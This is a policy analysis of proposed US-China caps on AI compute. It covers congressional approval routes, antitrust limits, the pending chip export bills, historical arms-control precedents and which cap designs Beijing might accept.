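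This would leave Washington poorly equipped to keep to a stock cap, because the agency would have no power over how many chips a company bought. Washington could more easily enforce a training-run threshold. The agency's evaluators would already work inside the companies and it could already stop a run, so Congress would mostly have to set the number. Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but this would limit time, not compute. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself and has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh.

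OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and they disclosed that the company had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh points out that they propose no role for government and no enforcement.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, which opposes the bill. The bill would bind American companies whatever China did, so Beijing would get an American limit without giving anything for it.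 Congress could fix this by delaying the limits until the president certifies that China has accepted matching ones.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a milder proposal: if automated AI research passes a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers. Total compute could keep growing, so this would not satisfy a stock cap either. Several of the institute's other ideas would help enforce such a cap, including a model data center that outsiders could fully verify and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing center.

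The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI company leaders signed with Trump on September 29, is not legally binding. Six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Neither step limits compute, though auditors could one day count chips. A company could also back out of these commitments without breaking the law.

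Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill. Trump could veto it, but he would have more reason to sign a bill if he had made a deal with Xi and needed the bill to keep it. That would give the Democrats some say over the deal's terms.

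### Why the companies can't just agree among themselves

Four or five companies own most of the relevant chips, so they could in principle cap themselves without waiting for Congress. But the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is one of the plainest examples. If the big cloud companies all agreed to stop adding chips, computing power would become scarcer and their customers would pay more. A customer who sues and wins gets three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

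Safety is not much of a defence in an antitrust case. A national society of engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 without asking whether it was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI company that said competition led to dangerous models would be making almost the same argument.

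On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim looks weak where it concerns asking for regulation, because the Supreme Court has since 1961 protected companies that lobby together. It would look much stronger if the companies had signed a compute cap. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

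A statutory cap would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying the law separately, without making any agreement with its rivals. Without a statute, the Defense Production Act may help. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the act allows companies to cooperate for national defence in ways that would normally break antitrust law. The government has to sponsor the agreement and supervise the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that no option less harmful to competition would work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods.

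The section that allows these agreements is one of the few parts of the Act with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so it will remain in force even if the rest lapses on December 11. It offers protection from lawsuits but doesn't require any company to join, so a company that refused could buy the chips that the others had given up.

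## Which agreement could Washington approve?

A president can allow chip sales to China by granting licences, but can't hold American companies to a compute cap without a new law. So the number of votes a deal needs in Congress depends mostly on whether it limits those companies.

### Four kinds of promise

An American president can make an international commitment in four main ways, according to the Congressional Research Service report *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023). A treaty under Article II of the Constitution needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both houses. An executive agreement binds the country under international law without a new vote in Congress. A political commitment isn't legally binding, though a government that breaks one may face other consequences.

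A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and no party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so it needs support from both parties. The INF Treaty got 93 votes. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, passed by 71 to 26 in 2010, with thirteen Republicans in favour. The Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999, with only 48 senators in favour.

The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. A condition that changes what the United States has promised is called a reservation, and the other country must agree to it too. If senators added a reservation that kept Chinese inspectors out of American data centers, the negotiators would have to ask China to accept it.

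Ordinary majorities are easier to win, although most bills need 60 senators to end debate before the Senate can vote. Trump used this route in December 2019, when a Democratic House approved his replacement for the North American Free Trade Agreement by 385 to 41 after Democrats won stronger labour rules. The Senate then approved it by 89 to 10.

| Deal | What Washington must do | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
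| China-only cap, in return for chips that officials may already license | Grant licences | None |
| China-only cap, in return for chips that Congress has banned | Change the ban | Both houses, with 60 senators to end debate |
| Mutual cap that companies follow voluntarily | Collect pledges | None, but nobody can enforce it |
| Binding mutual cap, as a congressional-executive agreement | Pass one bill that approves the deal and limits companies | Both houses, with 60 senators to end debate |
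| Binding mutual cap, as a treaty | Ratify it, then pass a bill that limits companies | 67 senators, then both houses |

Making a binding mutual cap a treaty would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, in addition to the easier vote the cap would need anyway. Some senators would still insist on a treaty. A 1961 federal law bars presidents from committing the country to limit its armaments except by treaty or with Congress's approval. A chip that serves a bank's customers is probably not an armament, but the law might apply to a cap that counted the Pentagon's chips.

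None of these routes fully protects a deal from later politicians. Congress can override a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement with a new statute, according to ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, although the United States would then violate international law. Presidents can also withdraw from treaties, as Trump did from the INF Treaty.

### What Congress asked for in 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two nuclear weapons agreements in May 1972. One was a treaty limiting missile defences, which the Senate approved by 88 to 2. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Secretary of State William Rogers described it to Nixon as "limited in scope and time" in a State Department letter (1972), and it went to both houses for ordinary approval instead of to the Senate as a treaty.

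The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 on 62 modern submarines, and the United States up to 710 on 44, according to the text published by NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. On land, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers and the United States had 1,054. Nixon's officials could answer that the United States had more warheads and many more bombers, neither of which the agreement limited.

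That didn't satisfy Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state. He expected the Soviet Union to catch up in warheads and keep its extra launchers, which would leave it ahead. He proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement, asking the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit American long-range forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The administration decided to support the amendment, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*, and the Senate adopted it by 56 to 35. Congress passed the resolution with the amendment included, and Nixon signed it on September 30 (U.S. Congress, 1972).

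The amendment was only a request, but later presidents followed it. In 1974 President Ford agreed with Brezhnev on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers each. The 1979 treaty that grew out of this also had equal limits, but it never came to a vote because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan while the Senate was considering it.

A compute cap could easily pass Jackson's test. The United States has roughly ten times China's compute, so even an equal ceiling would not leave it below China. But the United States feared falling behind in Jackson's time, and today's senators would be defending a lead. They would probably want a rule more like John Moolenaar's, in which American compute must stay at some multiple of Chinese compute. An equal ceiling or a 5:1 ratio cap would fail that test.

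Jackson's method may be more useful to a president than his test. He allowed a temporary deal and set conditions for the next one. A president could ask Congress to approve a compute cap for perhaps three years and accept its requirements for any longer one.

### What Congress could not stop in 2015

President Obama made the Iran deal as a political commitment, so he could join it without a vote in Congress. But the deal required him to suspend sanctions that Congress had written into law, which gave members a way to intervene. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015, which passed the Senate 98 to 1 and the House 400 to 25, made him submit the deal to Congress and wait before suspending those sanctions. The wait turned out to be sixty days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to stop him.

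Obama could veto such a resolution, and Congress could override the veto only with two-thirds of each house. The Iran deal could therefore survive with 34 senators willing to uphold a veto, whereas a treaty needs 67 senators in favour.

The Iran nuclear deal took effect even though majorities in both houses of Congress, which Republicans controlled, opposed it. In September 2015, 58 senators, including four Democrats, voted to move to a final vote on blocking the deal. That was two short of the 60 needed, so Obama didn't have to use his veto. The next day the House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal.

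The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was also easy to leave. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement made without Congress's approval "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018.

Congress currently has even less control over chip sales, which the administration has approved without a congressional vote. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump opened H200 sales to China on his own authority, in return for 25% of the proceeds. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) cites figures released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November. They show that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the two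 chipmakers had requested. Tencent and its subsidiaries alone could buy 150,000.

Most of those chips will probably never arrive. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite the approvals. But a president who can license 880,000 chips without a vote could also do so in exchange for a cap.

### The chip bills

That may change within weeks. Congress has passed a defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year for more than half a century, and members often attach other measures to it. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

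On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let three chip bills be added to the defense bill. This was his first signal of support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's approval was the last one needed. As of December 5, neither house has voted on the combined bill.

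| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Due to join the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Due to join the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar rules | Due to join the defence bill |
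| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control rented chips in the same way as exported ones | Not among the three |
| SCALE Act | Limit chip sales according to what China can make for itself | Not among the three |

The Commerce Department's November rule and the language in the AI OVERWATCH Act already do much of what the Remote Access Security Act was meant to do. Its sponsors and Moolenaar, who sponsors the SCALE Act, will have to reintroduce their bills if they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3.

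Congress could still drop the three bills from the defence bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, asked Congress to spare the chip industry again this year by passing a bill without such additions (Tiahrt (2026), *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that the existing restrictions were enough. Beijing objected as early as July, when members of Congress moved to put the three measures in the defence bill (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Trump could veto the whole package, but Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of the defence bill.

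If the bills pass, a China-only cap will be harder to approve. An 18-month ban starting this month would last until the middle of 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. Until then he could offer China H200s, which Beijing has been reluctant to import. To offer the Blackwell chips that might tempt it more, he would need an exception from the same members of Congress who had just voted for the ban.

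The 30-day window would matter less if it works like the review of foreign arms sales, where the president can veto a resolution that blocks a sale. In 2019 both houses voted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. He might get H200 licences through in the same way, with the support of a third of the senators.

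The MATCH Act raises a different problem because a president can't trade away a control that Congress has written into law unless the law lets him waive it. He can trade away one he imposed himself, as Trump did when he suspended the Affiliates Rule. The bills would put more pressure on China but leave the president with less to offer in exchange for a cap. The Chip Security Act is the exception, because its tracking would help inspectors count American chips under almost any deal.

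### The objection to selling chips

Opponents of chip relief say it arms a rival. When Trump announced the H200 sales, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security research institute, called the decision a grave error. The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the best Nvidia chip China could legally buy before. The Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models in its hospitals and is adding AI to its weapons. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD all got licences, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese army.

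A cap would limit China's total compute, but Beijing could still give its military priority. The military may need only a small share of the country's chips, so a cap loose enough for China to accept would probably leave the military plenty.

In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party adds that sales help China replace American chips later. It quotes Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said, "The purpose of importing is to catch up better." This is the more serious objection to a free sale, but a cap on China's whole stock would address it fairly directly, since Huawei could not keep adding chips once China reached the limit. The cap would work only if inspectors could count Huawei's chips.

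The committee also argues that memory and packaging are so scarce that each H200 sold to China takes supplies from American customers. That is a good reason not to sell the chips while American companies are still building. It would be a much weaker reason under a mutual cap, because American companies that had reached their limit would not need the supplies.

Members of Congress in both parties argue against selling, so the deal that needs the fewest votes is also the one they most openly dislike. At a hearing on December 3, Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted at the hearing that people were smuggling his company's chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills.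 In September she joined the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, at a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*).

### The objection to limiting American companies

A mutual cap draws the opposite complaint, that the United States would give up its lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". He was attacking Amodei's September essay, not a treaty, but many senators would say the same about a cap. Leavy thinks a country can win in AI either by making the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the United States would lose both chances by slowing down.

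His first point has little to do with compute. Chinese companies already lead in open-weight models, by his own account, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Chinese companies gained that lead with a tenth of the American compute. A stock cap would not stop an American company from releasing open-weight models too.

The second point is stronger. A training-run threshold would hold back the companies closest to superintelligence, and an equal threshold would let their Chinese rivals catch up. Supporters can reply that Leavy assumes China keeps going, whereas a deal would stop it too. But senators would have to trust inspectors to confirm that, and inspectors can't yet check training runs reliably. If China cheated on a one-sided cap, Washington could stop selling it chips the next day, but under a mutual cap, American companies that had stopped building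 for two years would need time to start again and recover their lead.

A proportional stock cap would be easier to defend in the Senate than a common threshold, because a president could point out that the US limit was still much higher than China's. Chip makers and cloud companies would fight either one, because both would reduce their sales.

### The Congress that arrives in January

Democrats will control both houses from January 3, 2027. They are no keener than Republicans to sell chips to China, and Warren would normally be next in line to chair the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls in the Senate. If Trump signed a China-only cap in 2027, Congress would probably respond with hearings, subpoenas and attempts to block the licences. But blocking them over his veto would take two-thirds of both houses, and Republicans will still have well over a third of the Senate. It is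 hard to say whether enough of them would back him, because so many have just supported the chip bills.

Limits on American companies have better prospects than they had in the outgoing Congress, because Democrats were already preparing AI legislation. Democrats would still need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Trump could bring Republicans along on an agreement he negotiated himself much more easily than a Democratic president could. The 2019 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada passed in roughly this way.

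Chips would be the difficult part of such a bargain. A mutual cap that also sent China large numbers of advanced chips would attract both objections, and the 60 votes would be very hard to find. If Washington offered to limit American compute, with little or no relief from chip export controls, Congress could approve the deal without voting to sell anything to Beijing. But Congress would still have to pass a statute requiring the richest companies in the country to stop buying chips.

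## Which agreement could Beijing accept?

Members of Congress dislike offering chips, the part of a deal that is supposed to tempt Beijing. Beijing may want them less than many in the American debate assume. It has turned away most of the H200s that Washington licensed without requiring a compute cap in return.

### What chip relief would be worth

The value of relief depends mainly on how many chips China can make for itself. In the Rhodium Group scenarios for 2030, strict controls would leave the United States with 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms if Chinese chip output grows weakly, and 5 times as much if it grows strongly. Under a transactional approach, with Chinese companies renting from big American cloud providers, the United States would have 5 times as much with weak growth and 3 times as much with strong growth.

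The table turns these ratios into amounts by setting the American total at 170 units.

| Chinese compute in 2030 | Weak Chinese output | Strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 10 | 34 |
| Transactional approach | 34 | 57 |
| Gain from relief | 3.4 times | 1.7 times |

The table assumes the same American total under both policies, which the ratios alone can't confirm. China would gain more than the table shows if American cloud companies built extra data centers at home to serve Chinese customers, and less if strict controls sent those chips to American buyers instead.

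With that caveat, relief adds about the same amount of compute in both columns, 24 units or 23. It more than triples China's compute in the first column only because China has so little of its own there. China reaches 34 units either with relief and a struggling Huawei or with a thriving Huawei and no relief. To Beijing, a successful chip industry is therefore worth roughly as much as all the relief in Rhodium's scenario, and Washington could not take that industry away.

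Most American estimates of Huawei's output are low. Anthropic's paper put Huawei's 2027 output at 2% of Nvidia's, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the same figure, based on a very generous forecast of four million Huawei chips. Feith compared about 6.89 million American-designed chips in 2026, counted as Nvidia B300 equivalents, with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. Huawei itself does not expect to match Nvidia's H200 until late 2027, according to *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025).

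If these estimates are right, relief is worth closer to 3.4 times than 1.7, and Beijing should want it. But the first two estimates come from people arguing for tighter controls. Chinese planners know more about Huawei's factories than any American, though they also have reasons to believe good news about those factories.

### Why Beijing has held back the H200

In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Together they have about as much processing power as the 800,000 chips that SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei could make in 2025.

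Beijing had let some chips through, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training models but should prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than a quarter of the roughly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington had approved by May.

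Chinese companies would have bought more chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips, which Washington doesn't allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan.

The government has two main reasons to refuse what its companies want. One is to protect Huawei's market, since Huawei needs customers to fund its next chips and find faults in its current ones. Phillips-Robins cites a report that the Ministry of State Security considered making buyers explain why Huawei's products would not meet their needs. The other is the worry that Washington could change its mind. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again in July. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's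 exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Nvidia itself stopped H200 sales this November, which must have strengthened that worry.

Beijing therefore deliberately kept the July opening narrow. Feng (2026) writes in *Game-changer?* that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while staying focused on self-sufficiency. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese companies must also keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. They could still use the chips there, and Huawei would keep most of the domestic market. The US rule of November 16 on data centers in third countries then put that arrangement at risk.

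Beijing has also organised its government to pursue self-reliance. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang runs both the party's science commission and its leading group on semiconductors, so one official can approve mergers and direct research money to whatever China cannot yet make. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes a national network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power across the country like an electricity grid. The network's target for 2025 was over 300 exaflops, roughly the combined speed of 300,000 H200s if both are measured at the same precision. Beijing would find it awkward to sign a limit on compute while it has targets for increasing it.

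Washington offered H200s without asking for a cap, and Beijing mostly declined, so it seems unlikely to accept a cap to get the same chips. A better offer might work, since Chinese buyers pay more than three times as much for Blackwell servers. Remote access might appeal more than chips, because it would threaten Huawei's domestic sales less. Beijing would probably value chipmaking machines most, because they would help Huawei instead of competing with it, but Congress is trying hardest to withhold those.

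### What limits China has accepted before

China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for more than twenty years, then joined it in March 1992. It qualified as one of the five recognised nuclear powers because it had tested a bomb before the treaty's cut-off date of January 1967. The treaty did not cap the number of Chinese warheads, and the inequality Beijing had complained about now worked in its favour.

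The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, was more demanding. China had to declare its former weapons plants and open commercial chemical factories to international inspectors. It accepted this under rules that apply to every member.

China has accepted a numerical limit on its own forces at least once. In 1997 it signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan on troops within 100 kilometres of their shared borders. China could keep 130,400 there, and the other four together could keep the same number. The two sides also agreed to exchange information and allow inspections.

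These examples suggest that Beijing will sign a limit that treats it as an equal or puts it in the privileged group. They are weaker evidence about compute than they may appear, because China has never agreed to limit something it was trying to expand as fast as it could. It was already shrinking its army in 1997, and by its own account it had given up chemical weapons before it joined the convention.

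Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison. In July 2020, the Trump administration pressed Beijing to join three-way arms control talks, and Beijing refused. Fu Cong, the Foreign Ministry's arms control chief, said China would take part the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew it wouldn't. China held arms control talks with the Biden administration in November 2023, but suspended them the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

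Beijing has since accepted three-way talks on nuclear risk. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin released in Shenzhen on November 19, the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They did not mention a limit on anyone's arsenal.

### What Chinese officials say about limiting AI

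China's basic position dates from October 2023, when it published a Global AI Governance Initiative. The Initiative states that every country, whatever its size or strength, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". A Chinese diplomat could quote this against any cap that set a lower limit for China than for the United States.

Amodei's September essay, which also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, drew a much sharper response. The Commerce Ministry treated Amodei, a company executive, as if he spoke for the White House. It called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

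Researchers quoted in the state-owned *Global Times* made the argument in more detail. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei admitted pacing would eventually need Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Most of this criticism is of combining a slowdown with chip controls. The Foreign Ministry went further and dismissed the danger itself when it called the pacing campaign "fearmongering". Beijing would have to drop that view, at least in private, before it gave up much compute for safety.

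Beijing's statements about chips are consistent. On November 17 a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the new American rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In October, after Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, the Commerce Ministry said that China places equal emphasis on "development and security" and keeps its AI safe and controllable, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That position is compatible with safety rules, but it is not evidence that Beijing would slow development to get them.

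Chinese positions sound more flexible in private. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who met party advisers and laboratory directors in Beijing this spring, wrote in Townhall that they all complained about export controls, limits on remote access and the Entity List, in that order, and then asked to shift the conversation from competition to "managed risk". Beall is a single source and is advocating a policy, but his account is consistent with the AI dialogue that the two governments agreed on in September.

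Beijing also wants more than chips. *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies four aims that Xi took to Washington in September: keeping the trade truce, easing technology restrictions, winning recognition as a great power of equal stature, and weakening American support for Taiwan. He made no progress on technology restrictions. In return for a cap, Xi could ask for concessions on any of the four. Trump has already called a delayed arms package for Taiwan, worth about $14 billion, a negotiating chip.

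### Would China keep to a cap?

China's record partly supports both sides of this argument. A few years after China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, used in centrifuges, to an uninspected nuclear laboratory in Pakistan. Washington protested, and in May 1996 Beijing promised not to help such facilities again.

More recently the usual problem has been slow delivery. China is on course to meet its 2026 pledge to buy American soybeans, but it has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it promised, and its rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before last year's trade war. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), another Reuters report, former Foreign Ministry official Shen Weizhong says Beijing has learned not to keep its side of a promise "all at once". Shen expects it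 to deliver step by step, which leaves it with something to withhold if Washington turns tougher. American negotiators would want to release chips in instalments for the same reason. The two approaches could be compatible, but each government might instead wait for the other to go first.

Smuggling is the most common reason for doubting that a cap would hold. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is enough electricity for roughly a million H100s, including their servers and cooling. The smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can enter China without any official record that an inspector could trust. It does not show that Beijing breaks agreements, because the smugglers were breaking American law rather than a Chinese promise.

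The H200s in Hong Kong are evidence to the contrary. Chinese officials kept nearly all of them out for months, even though Chinese companies badly wanted the chips and American officials had licensed them. Only small quantities got in through intermediaries, according to Reuters' sources. Beijing can evidently hold its companies to a limit on chips when the limit serves its own policy, but it is unclear whether it would do so for a limit that served Washington's.

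### Six caps, seen from Beijing

Under a one-sided cap, Washington might offer China enough chips and remote access to reach 34 units, then hold it there. If Huawei does badly, China would have 34 units in 2030 instead of 10, and the cap would barely restrict it. If Huawei does well, China would have reached 34 units without the deal, so it would have accepted a limit on its own industry just to get there a few years earlier. So the deal is most attractive to a Chinese leader who expects China's own chip policy to fail, and few officials would want to defend a treaty on those grounds. Critics could also accuse them of signing a new unequal treaty, and the deal would not bring the growth that made the WTO's one-sided terms bearable.

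Washington should worry if Beijing accepted such a cap quickly. Chinese officials know more about Huawei's prospects than Washington does, so quick acceptance would suggest that they expected its output to be weak. The cap would then restrict very little, and most of the deal's effect would come from the chips. If Huawei did better than they had expected, they would be tempted to leave its newest chips out of China's declaration, and inspectors would find those chips the hardest to count.

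An equal ceiling suits Beijing far better than a one-sided cap. It fits the "equal rights" principle of the 2023 initiative and resembles the troop limits of 1997. Under a ceiling of 50 units, American firms would have to give up 120 of their 170 units, while China would stay under the limit in 2030 even with strong domestic output and no American chips. Beijing could sign this agreement without any relief from chip export controls.

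Beijing would have reasons to refuse a lower ceiling. If output grew strongly, a ceiling of 20 units would leave Chinese factories idle, and Beijing would still have to admit inspectors. It would also ask about American-owned data centers in the Gulf. China would have little reason to cheat until it got close to the limit.

China's nuclear diplomacy suggests that Beijing would not prefer a ratio cap to a one-sided cap, even though a ratio cap would also stop American firms from getting further ahead. Under a 5:1 ratio, the United States might keep its 170 units and China could have 34, the same number as under the one-sided cap. But China refused to discuss numbers while the United States had many times its warheads, and a 5:1 ratio would write into a treaty the inferior status that Xi is trying to escape.

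Beijing might sign if the ratio between the US and Chinese caps narrowed on a fixed schedule, or if the agreement gave China a status that other countries lacked. If the ratio never narrowed, hiding chips would be the only way for China to catch up, so the risk of cheating would grow every year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for special status, since it recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states. A deal that named the United States and China as the two leading AI powers, and kept tighter limits for everyone else, would give Xi much of the recognition he wants. It would also contradict Beijing's defence of every country's equal right to AI, though a similar contradiction did not stop China from joining the treaty in 1992.

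Whether or not a freeze is fair, it would remove American chips as an incentive for Beijing to sign. If China may not add compute, it can import American chips only to replace its own, and Beijing has been trying to prevent Nvidia's chips from replacing Huawei's. Washington would have to offer tariff cuts or something else instead. Beijing's reason to sign is that a freeze in 2027 would hold the American lead at 6:1 or 7:1, the ratio Rhodium expects that year unless controls tighten. Without a deal, strict controls and weak Chinese output would widen the lead to 17:1 by 2030. But strong output would narrow it to 5:1, and a freeze would rule that out. Beijing has staked so much on Huawei that it would probably refuse.

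Equal percentage cuts look worse still. Chinese companies that now pay triple for an H200 server would have to switch off a fifth of what they have. Beijing holds that the countries with the most nuclear warheads should cut first, and it would have to give up that position to accept equal cuts. It could point out that American firms would lose seven units of compute for every one that Chinese firms lost, but this would not reassure a company already short of chips. Beijing seems unlikely to sign unless American cuts came well before its own. Companies that did have to cut would also have a strong incentive to hide machines.

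The appeal of a training-run threshold to Beijing depends more on a single number than that of any other design. A threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would restrain American companies and, for now, leave Chinese ones almost untouched. It would apply the same limit to both countries, and it fits the "managed risk" that Beall heard about in Beijing. Huawei would not have to make fewer chips, and no Chinese company would have to give up chips it already has. China might sign such a deal with little or no chip relief.

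A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned DeepSeek's V3, and Beijing would be much less willing to accept it. Beijing has let H200s into the country only for training, so it clearly thinks that larger runs matter. It would accept a lower threshold more readily if Chinese laboratories found that their own models posed the dangers the Foreign Ministry has dismissed.

This is also the rule that China could break most easily, because inspectors can't yet reliably tell what a cluster is computing. The national network that CSIS describes makes inspection harder in one respect, because it is meant to let users draw on computing centers in many places. Beijing would have similar doubts about American companies, which have far more spare compute where they could hide a forbidden run.
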